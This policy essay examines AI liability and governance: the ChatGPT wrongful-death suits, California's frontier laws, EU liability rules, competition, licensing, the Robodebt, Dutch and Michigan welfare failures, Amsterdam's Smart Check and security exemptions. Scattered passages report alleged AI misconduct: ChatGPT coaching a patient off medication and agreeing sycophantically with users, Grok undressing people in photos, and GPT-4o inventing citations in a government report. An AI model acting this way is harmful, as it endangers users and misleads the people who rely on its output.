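Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped their case with 11 others and paused all 12 until another judge took charge (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping, and Adam's father opposed it. Five of the eight cases in the original request for grouping concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026).

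The lawyers who made that request blame ChatGPT's design, including a memory that stored intimate details, a human-like manner and a tendency to agree with users. They also say that OpenAI released it without reasonable testing or warnings. The focus on design could help them in court. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a 14-year-old's death to proceed against Character.AI, another chatbot company, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle similar suits, but AI Productivity points out that a settlement sets no precedent.

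OpenAI disputes fault and causation. It argues that Adam broke its terms of use, points to a term telling users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth, and says he had suicidal thoughts years before he used it (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). In suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). In the suits over the school shooting in British Columbia, it says it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats (Field, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, 2026).

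None of the cases against OpenAI appears to have reached a verdict by late November 2026. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He ruled that a related state case should not stop the federal one, but did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths. More families sued in October, including one whose 15-year-old had died, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them.

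Another of that month's suits concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy who died after ChatGPT allegedly coached her to stop her medication. Her parents' lawyers point out that OpenAI's published rules set a firm limit against reproducing copyrighted text but give less authority to the guidance against regulated medical advice. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," they write in the complaint, quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI may treat the two differently because copyright owners have more money and lawyers than patients do. If so, successful suits by patients could change which rules a company makes firm.

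Lawsuits can change products before any verdict. Thubron reports that the Raine suit led OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. The company relaxed some restrictions on mental health conversations a month later, so pressure from a lawsuit may not last.

State governments have also sued. Eight attorneys general filed suits on 14 October, mainly accusing OpenAI of making false claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The complaints cover suicide, violence, dangerous medical advice and AI agents that commit computer crimes. They cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa makes a separate claim over the testing of agents. Oregon sued in November for at least $2.035 billion, with claims that include negligence and public nuisance, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2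 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026).

These suits offer some of the best evidence for the common-cause argument. The attorneys general accuse one company of neglecting both its users' safety and the control of its agents, and they rely on general laws with no compute threshold. They also draw on warnings from whistleblowers, so protecting employees can help injured users when someone is able to sue. But these are allegations, and the harms Bernard and Hendrix list don't include discrimination by an employer or a public agency.

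### What California dropped

The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. If a violation led to harm, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a later violation, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*. For a model with $500 million in computing costs, the maximum fines would have been $50 million for the first violation and $150 million for a later one. The bill would also have cancelled contract terms that shifted this liability to customers, a provision close to what AI Now had asked for.

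Newsom said in his veto message that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable" (quoted by the California State Assembly). The consequences in SB 53 are much milder. The law doesn't make developers liable for harm their models cause, and Wiener ended one message announcing its terms with "No liability", as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports. Legislators later cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

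Families like the Raines lost less from this change than it might seem, because the duty in SB 1047 concerned catastrophes and the Attorney General would have enforced it. They can still sue under ordinary tort law, since SB 53 doesn't give developers immunity. But the threat of a $50 million fine might have led companies to test models more carefully, and some of those tests could have revealed dangers to individual users.

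### Which injuries EU law compensates

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved fault, courts could in some cases have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output. These rules could have helped a rejected job applicant seek compensation for discrimination from an employer as well as from a software company. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

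The EU did adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI, as a product, so a company couldn't use OpenAI's argument from the Florida cases against a claim under it. Manufacturers can't exclude their liability to an injured person by contract. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or its causal link to the injury once the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer of a defective model inside someone else's product can also be liable, whatever the model's size.

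These advantages apply only to certain injuries:

| Harm | Compensation under the new Directive |
|---|---|
| Suicide after chatbot use | Yes, if a defect caused the death |
| Psychological injury | Yes, if it is medically recognised |
| Loss of personal files | Yes, unless the owner used them for professional purposes |
| Wrongly stopped benefit payments | No, if the loss is only financial |
| Loss of privacy | Not by itself |
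| Job rejection because of ethnicity | Not by itself |

The Directive's recitals list discrimination among the harms that don't create a claim on their own. The rejected applicant must rely on equality law, without the easier rules of proof in the withdrawn proposal. A wrongly arrested man could claim for a psychological injury caused by a software defect, but not just for spending a night in a cell.

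Ordinary discrimination law may also apply to software companies in the United States. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected applicant sued the company that supplied employers with screening software. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. She did not find in either decision that Workday had discriminated. Both decisions depended on the company's role in hiring, not the size of its model.

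### Competition law

Competition authorities can block mergers, ban some exclusive deals and occasionally break up companies. Customers with a real choice can leave a careless supplier, and a smaller company may have less influence over the laws it must follow. Customer choice helps with present harms only if customers want what the affected people want. A police force with more suppliers to choose from, for example, might pick the one with the most powerful surveillance tools.

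A competition claim may have little to do with safety, as a case in Texas shows. In August 2025 Elon Musk's companies X Corp and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that an exclusive deal to put ChatGPT on iPhones shut out rivals such as xAI's Grok. Apple has settled, and OpenAI denies that the deal is exclusive. The trial is due to start on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). A victory for Musk's companies might give iPhone users more choice, but it would benefit xAI, even though Grok digitally undressed women and children in photographs.

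More competition could also increase the pressure to release models early. An agreement between developers to delay a dangerous model could break competition law, which generally bans rivals from agreeing to restrict supply. People who fear a catastrophe may therefore want an exemption for safety agreements. Others will worry that companies would use it to keep out new rivals.

### Licensing and the cost of compliance

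Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it trains, releases or uses certain AI systems. It must produce evidence of safety to get that permission, whereas liability usually applies only after someone is hurt. A regulator can also suspend the licence. None of the three state frontier laws requires permission to release a model.

Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he supported licences for the most capable models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license both advanced general-purpose models and models for high-risk uses such as face recognition. Their proposal would therefore have directly covered some present harms.

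Critics object that large companies benefit from such rules because they can afford to comply. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05 percent of it, while one with $20 million spends a quarter. Evidence from privacy law suggests a similar effect. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) found that a week after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, the websites studied used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers was 17 percent more concentrated. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones.

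Opponents of SB 1047, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said its liability terms would stifle "Little Tech", according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Supporters of such laws reply that thresholds spare small companies, which is convincing for the frontier laws. SB 53's fullest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a $5 million cost would take less than 1 percent of it. The cost of training a frontier model is a much greater obstacle to a new competitor. The public computing cluster planned in SB 53 was meant to widen access to AI development, according to *What They Are Saying*, a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

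The same reply works badly for present harms. A company with 20 employees can sell hiring software that rejects thousands of people, and a threshold that exempts the company would leave them unprotected. Lawmakers could instead base the duty on how the software is used and keep compliance cheap. For example, a public body could provide the software that calculates impact ratios for bias audits. Requiring a licence for every hiring tool would be harder to justify, because the delay and paperwork could drive out small suppliers without making the remaining tools fairer.

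### Power that developers don't have

One of Brauner and Chan's examples shows the limit of the common-cause argument. They describe how the Dutch tax administration used risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. They attribute this to a search for efficiency, but the administration had no competitors and no product to release. Breaking up every large AI company would not have limited the administration's power to demand money from those families.

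*A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) calls the choice between present harms and existential risk a false dichotomy, but it distinguishes between risks that come from a system's capabilities and risks that arise when people use it. A model that helps judges decide on bail may be biased because of its training data, which its developer could correct. Judges may also come to rely on the model so heavily that the public loses trust in the courts. The developer can warn against this, but only the courts can decide how much weight judges give the model's score.

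If a large developer faces stricter rules, police forces and employers can buy from a smaller company or build a simple model themselves. Weakening developers can also strengthen the institutions that use AI on people. Anthropic used its corporate power to resist a government when it refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance from a military contract. A smaller company that depended on that contract would have found it harder to refuse.

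## Public-sector failures that rules for AI developers would not have prevented

Some of the worst documented harm from automated decisions has come from public agencies using simple software, much of which they designed or specified themselves. Investigators have examined three such failures in detail, in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan. In a fourth case, Amsterdam officials knew about the Dutch failure and took most of the precautions that critics recommend, but their system still didn't work well enough to keep.

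### Robodebt: a correct sum and a false debt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to find people it had overpaid in social security benefits. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes how it worked. The benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, which recipients had to report. The tax office held only totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The system divided the total evenly across the fortnights, compared the result with the person's reports and sent a letter about any difference. If the person didn't reply or couldn't document the real figures, the system treated the average as true and calculated a debt.

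A simplified example with invented figures shows the error. Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn A$150 without losing any of it, and every further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. A woman earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing and receives A$6,500. The system would calculate:

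A$26,000 earned in the year ÷ 26 fortnights = A$1,000 a fortnight

(A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.50 = A$425 overpaid each fortnight

A$425 × 13 fortnights on the benefit = A$5,525 owed

The tax office's total and the arithmetic are both correct, but she owes nothing because she earned nothing in the fortnights when she claimed. If she had missed the letters, the system would also have added a 10 percent recovery fee, bringing the alleged debt to A$6,077.50.

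Averaging income sometimes favoured the recipient. Someone on the same benefit all year who earned A$300 every second fortnight should lose A$75 of her benefit in each of those fortnights, but would lose nothing if her income were averaged to A$150 a fortnight. As acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Glenn (2017) found in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that the department had never modelled how often it overestimated or underestimated debts.

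Very few of these recipients had steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed government data for the later royal commission, reports in an Austaxpolicy article that only about 5 percent of people with earnings on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income throughout the year. Among those on youth payments, the share was less than 3 percent.

A security guard in Glenn's review worked casual shifts and said he had claimed only when he had no work. He confirmed the tax office's figure online because it was the correct annual total, and received a demand for A$3,777.43. After he asked for a reassessment and gave more detail about his earnings, the department reduced the debt to zero.

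Before Robodebt, officials checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. If a recipient couldn't supply payslips, officials used their legal powers to get payroll records from the employer, and they averaged income only as a last resort. The department planned about 783,000 checks for 2016–17, 39 times as many. To make this possible, it stopped asking employers and left recipients to find the records, some six years old and from businesses that had closed.

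The government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each, and collected A$751 million, which it later promised to refund. It will also pay up to A$548.5 million under a new settlement, on top of A$112 million under an earlier one, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The judge referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts. The government had expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the programme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

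Complaints and press reports made the problem public in late 2016, but government lawyers had warned officials in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing that proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The scheme ended only after Deanna Amato, a former student, brought a test case in 2019 and the government conceded that her debt was invalid.

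### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards childcare costs in advance and checks it later. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to give each application a risk score. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used applicants' nationality as an indicator of risk, and called this unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores.

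The administration's reading of the law then made small mistakes ruinous. Suppose childcare cost a family €12,000, of which the allowance covered €10,000. If the parents could document only €1,700 of their €2,000 share, the administration could reclaim the whole €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childminding agency.

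An agency lawyer advised in 2017 that the administration had treated some parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors set the advice aside. A lawyer for some of the families, the national ombudsman and journalists at RTL Nieuws and Trouw exposed the scandal. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

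The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, or at least €1.2 billion in total before any further compensation. Nobody can say exactly how many of these parents the risk model harmed, because many families came under suspicion in other ways.

### MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to process claims and detect fraud. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that, because of a fault in importing data, MiDAS often accused people of fraud without all the information it needed. MiDAS could also spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did with annual earnings.

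When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had deliberately given false information. If the claimant didn't reply in time, the system could find fraud without any official looking at the case. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a class action alleged the questions went to online accounts where claimants never saw them. Many had stopped claiming benefits and had no reason to log in. Michigan law at the time set a penalty of four times the overpayment, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest.

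Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in less than two years. The state first reviewed about 22,400 cases that the computer had decided alone and found that 93 percent of the decisions were wrong. It then turned to about 28,000 others, many of which had involved staff to some degree. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the state had reversed 47.5 percent of those it reviewed in 2017. The figures suggest that human involvement reduced the errors but still left many, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

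Claimants' lawyers, local reporters and the state's Auditor General exposed the failure. The state refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to a $20 million settlement. It also awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace the system, according to Bridge Michigan.

### Which of the tools would have applied

If the American frontier laws had been in force in all these places, they would have covered none of the four systems. Robodebt's formula involved no training, and the other three systems used far too little training compute to qualify.

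Robodebt's false debts would not have met the frontier laws' threshold of US$1 billion in property damage, because a demand for money is not damage to property. This is true even though the debts totaled more than US$1 billion at the exchange rates of the time.

A disclosure duty on developers would have done little in Australia, even if it had no compute threshold. The department had designed the scheme itself, so the duty would have fallen on officials who had kept income averaging out of a Cabinet proposal. A technical audit might have made matters worse. Glenn's review, which was partly an audit, concluded that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department. This was true of the calculation, and the finding helped the scheme survive for another two and a half years.

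Whistleblower protection at AI companies would not have covered the government lawyers in Australia or the Netherlands, who in any case gave their warnings inside their own agencies, as part of their jobs. They needed a requirement that their superiors act on the advice or explain in writing why they hadn't.

MiDAS is the strongest case for rules on suppliers, provided those rules apply to models of any size. A company that installs such a system may know that data is missing or that nobody reviews the system's decisions. Claimants sued both state officials and companies that had worked on MiDAS. Supplier testing and a duty to report faults could have warned the state earlier, but the state would still have had to stop sending fraud accusations.

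The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are more relevant to these cases because they depend on how a system is used, but they cover only AI. The Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which is a fair description of Robodebt. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, said Robodebt was "not technically an AI system".

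| Case | American frontier laws | EU high-risk rules, if they had been in force | Check most likely to have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Not covered | Probably not covered, because it followed fixed rules | Published legal advice before launch |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Not covered | Risk model covered, but not the all-or-nothing rule | Proportionate repayment, and tests by nationality |
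| MiDAS | Not covered | Depends on how much of it followed fixed rules | Notice that reached people, and a human decision |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Not covered | Covered | The city's own pilot, which led it to stop |

### Checks by the agency that makes the decision

An impact assessment is a document that an agency writes before it launches a system, explaining what the system is for, what law allows it, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Canada has required one for many automated federal decisions since 2020. Officials answer a questionnaire that places the system on one of four impact levels, and a person must make the final decision at the top two.

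An honest assessment would have stopped Robodebt, because it would have had to describe income averaging and cite a law that allowed it. But officials who left averaging out of a Cabinet proposal could have left it out of an assessment too. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended attaching the legal advice itself to any new proposal that goes to ministers. Problems are harder to hide when ministers have the original advice instead of only a summary.

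A human reviewer needs an explanation of the system's output, enough time, access to the underlying records and permission to overrule the system. The Dutch reviewers couldn't properly question a score that nobody had explained to them. The old Australian process met most of these conditions, but the department gave it up because it was slow.

A notice has to reach the person, explain the accusation and leave enough time to answer it. The early Robodebt letters omitted the telephone number of the team that handled the cases and didn't clearly explain that averaging could increase the debt. In Michigan, the state auditor found that poor notice had kept people from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). When people did appeal, judges upheld only 8 percent of the fraud findings. But the backlog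 of appeals exceeded 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), so even people who won could wait a long time.

One person's successful appeal may not help others with the same problem. By May 2017, an Australian tribunal had rejected income averaging in about 29 cases. The department neither changed the method nor asked a court to decide whether it was lawful. It could treat each loss as a problem with one person's debt, while hundreds of thousands of others faced demands based on the same formula. The Royal Commission recommended that officials identify tribunal decisions with wider consequences and send them to senior staff, and that the tribunal's successor publish important ones. The Dutch experience is more discouraging because the highest court sided with the agency for years.

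Testing outcomes by group would probably have exposed the role of nationality in the Dutch model. It would have been less useful for Robodebt, which harmed people with irregular earnings, whatever their sex or ethnicity. The department needed to compare a random sample of Robodebt debts with payslips, as Glenn suggested. If a quarter of the debts had been wrong, a sample of 100 would have contained at least ten wrong ones more than 99.9 percent of the time. A few officials could have checked a sample that size in weeks, before the department sent hundreds of thousands of letters.

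The Royal Commission also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to audit the systems that make them. The framework would include a clear path to review, plain explanations and published business rules. These recommendations would cover any automated system, whether it uses simple division or a language model. The government accepted all the commission's recommendations at least in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, and later held a public consultation on a framework.

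Progress since Robodebt has been slow. In an April 2026 statement, *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat*, the independent member of parliament Chaney said that "nothing has changed" and that new automated tools in aged care and disability support gave people little power to override them. Law professor Terry Carney is more positive about the legal reforms. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that they protect individual rights better but do little about the structural reasons for such schemes. A minister who wants large savings from welfare recipients will still have a motive to find a fast way to accuse them.

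### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted to avoid such failures when it designed Smart Check, a system that scored new welfare applications to help the city decide which ones to investigate for errors or fraud. An official would look more closely at flagged applications, and the model couldn't refuse anyone a benefit. A joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw, published in June 2025, followed the project from design to cancellation.

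The city chose a type of model whose scores officials could explain. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as previous benefit claims and assets, and left out nationality, sex and age. The city hired outside experts, tested the model for bias and consulted a council that represents benefit recipients. The council opposed the project, partly because it objected to treating applicants as suspects at all, but the city went ahead.

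The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals, although its inputs did not include nationality. Other inputs can be correlated with nationality. For example, someone who moved to the country recently will have a shorter record with the city.

The developers corrected this by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose investigators had found problems with 200 of 500 Dutch applicants and 300 of 500 non-Dutch applicants. If nationality had made no difference, they would have found 250 in each group. One common method counts each Dutch case with a problem as 250 ÷ 200, or 1.25 cases, and each non-Dutch one as 250 ÷ 300, or about 0.83. It adjusts the cases without problems in the same way. The model is then less likely to learn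 that facts associated with foreign nationality predict a problem.

The corrected model looked fairer on past data, so in 2023 the city tried it on real applications for about three months. It flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding applications with real problems. It was also biased in a new direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often than others. The city cancelled the project that November, after spending roughly €500,000.

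Reweighting removes a pattern from old records, but it doesn't guarantee equal error rates across groups of new applicants. Correcting for nationality can also change the results for women or any other group the developers weren't adjusting for. These effects are hard to judge in a small pilot, because each subgroup may contain only a few wrongly flagged people.

Defenders of deployment-side safeguards can fairly call this a success, because Amsterdam found the fault before it used the model on everyone, published what it had learned and stopped. Rotterdam, by contrast, had used its fraud model for years before reporters tested it. But Amsterdam had set out to build a fair and useful system, and its safeguards could only show that it had failed. Stopping the project still depended on an elected official who was willing to cancel it. The decisions went back to caseworkers, who may have biases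 that nobody measures as carefully.

The objection from the recipients' council also remained unanswered. A pilot can estimate how often a system wrongly flags someone, but whether a city should score welfare applicants for suspicion is a political choice that neither pilots nor rules for developers settle.

### When agencies buy general-purpose models

All four systems are older than the current wave of AI purchases, which is the best reason to doubt that future failures will resemble theirs. In August 2025 the US government's purchasing agency announced deals that offered federal agencies ChatGPT and Claude for about a dollar a year. If hundreds of agencies use the same few models, a fault in one model can affect all of them. Its developer could prevent more harm by correcting the fault once than any single agency could by running its own tests.

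Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automates penalties for jobseekers, and published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation attributed to the judgment in Amato's Robodebt case. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it repaid part of its fee. The department said the recommendations still stood.

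Language models by their nature tend to produce convincing falsehoods, so better work by the developer would have helped a public body in this case. But the frontier laws wouldn't have required that work. Outside estimates put GPT-4o below California's compute threshold, and a false citation isn't a catastrophic risk. Disclosure alone wouldn't have been enough either, since OpenAI already warned users that its models make things up, and someone at Deloitte or the department still had to check the footnotes.

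In a case at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, the model and its user were more evenly to blame. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a member of the Trump administration's cost-cutting team had used a general-purpose model to pick out contracts the department could cancel. The model valued more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only $35,000. That was partly the model's fault, but the staff member had given it only the first 10,000 characters of each contract and vague instructions about which services were essential. He told ProPublica that he expected people to check the results. A more reliable model might have got the values right, but it couldn't have judged services described on pages it wasn't given.

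An agency that rents a general-purpose model depends on its developer in a way that Amsterdam did not. The city controlled its own model, so the version it tested was the version it used. An agency may test a rented model by group and find months later that the developer has replaced it. SB 53 could help somewhat, because the agency could treat a frontier developer's transparency report on a new or modified model as a signal to test again, though smaller changes may not trigger a report. A contract would protect the agency better if it required the developer to give notice of every change and to keep the old version available until the agency has finished testing the new one.

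## Exemptions for national security and law enforcement

Investigators could reconstruct the welfare failures in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan because the agencies eventually had to hand over their records. Police forces and intelligence services can often withhold theirs, and several AI laws exempt them or give them easier rules.

An exemption usually takes one of three forms. A law may exclude an activity entirely, so an intelligence service that scans a crowd for a suspected spy has no duties under it. It may ban a practice but allow exceptions, so police who normally can't scan the crowd can do so to find a kidnapped child. Or it may impose a duty but keep the results secret, so police must register their face-recognition software in a database that the public can't read. A regulator with access to that database can still ask about an entry, but an excluded activity doesn't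 have to be registered at all.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, and governments that join it must ensure that AI is developed and used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has no compute threshold, so it can cover a police force's face-recognition software as well as a frontier model.

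Article 3 of the text published by the Council of Europe (2024) sets different rules for four kinds of activity:

- Governments must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them.
- For other companies, a government can apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures".
- A government need not apply the convention to national security, but its activities must still comply with international law, including human-rights law.
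- National defence is outside the convention altogether.

The convention's rule for companies is weak because its explanatory report accepts voluntary measures (Council of Europe, 2024). Norway has promised to apply the full obligations to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures, according to the declarations in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU declared that it would rely on its AI Act.

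According to the explanatory report, the convention covers ordinary police work as long as national security isn't at stake. A police force using facial recognition to look for a shoplifter would therefore have to comply, even if an intelligence service used the same software. But the government makes the initial decision about whether a case concerns national security.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the provision a "blanket exemption". That is fair for the convention's own duties, such as transparency and oversight, but older treaties still apply. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights didn't need an AI treaty to find that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights to privacy and free expression after police used face recognition to identify and find him. Glukhin could complain because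 the police had arrested and prosecuted him, but someone an intelligence service quietly tracks may never learn there is anything to challenge.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but only the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member, had ratified it. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning it is binding in form but has so far served mainly as a signal. Signatories must already avoid acts that would defeat its purpose. Once it takes effect, a conference of its parties will begin to interpret it and monitor compliance, which may be one reason governments hesitate to ratify.

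### The EU's exclusion and its police exceptions

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* page. The exclusion applies to these systems whoever operates them, so it also covers face-recognition software that a private company builds only for an intelligence service. If police later use the same software to look for burglars, the Act applies to that use.

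In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that this exclusion conflicts with a 2020 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that national security activities fall outside EU law only when the state acts alone, without imposing duties on private companies. Vogiatzoglou also expects the exclusion to matter less than it seems, because few suppliers will want to build separate versions for intelligence services and police, and because EU data protection law still applies when a company first collected the personal data.

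Ordinary police work is covered by the Act, which bans police from using live face recognition in public places. In live recognition, software compares people's faces with a watchlist as they walk past a camera. The European Parliament had supported a full ban in June 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*, but national governments wanted exceptions for police. Under the final text, a country can pass a law that allows live recognition for three purposes:

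- to search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- to find suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Before they start scanning, police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get permission from a court or an independent authority, according to *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, an online copy of the ban. In an urgent case, they can start scanning and ask for permission within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results, according to the recital reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX.

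*AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) explains that the ban doesn't cover searches of recordings. This matters because many known wrongful arrests began with a still image, such as a frame from a security camera. The Act treats software for such searches as high-risk. From December 2027, police will need authorisation for some of these searches and may not rely solely on a match to take action that harms someone's legal position.

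Police and migration entries in the closed section of the EU database contain less information than public ones, and only the Commission and certain national authorities can read them. A supervisor could use an entry to start an inspection, but a defence lawyer couldn't look up which software had identified her client. For exceptional reasons of public security, a national authority can also let police use a system for a limited time before the usual checks are complete.

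### American federal and state rules

White House budget office memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets rules for how US federal agencies use AI. For high-impact uses, an agency must test the system, assess its effects, monitor it, train the staff who oversee it and offer people a way to appeal. The rules have no compute threshold, and identifying people in public places by their faces is presumed to be high-impact. Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app, without a finished assessment until the April 2026 compliance deadline.

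An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office but doesn't need a court's permission, which European police need to use live biometric recognition.

The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence work, military command and weapons. It doesn't bind state or local police either, and they have made most of the known wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches.

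The state frontier laws are largely irrelevant to face recognition, but they also contain security exemptions. They let developers redact published safety documents to protect national security as well as trade secrets. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. The public could therefore know least about a frontier model's risks when the customer is an army or an intelligence agency.

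### Wrongful arrests after a false match

Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project has counted at least 16 known cases in which US police wrongfully arrested someone because of a face match, according to *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* (Attack of the Fanboy, September 2026). In June, *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* (Common Dreams) put the number at 15 or more. The real number is probably higher, because suspects may never learn that a face match led police to them. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union said that police sometimes deliberately avoid recording their use of AI.

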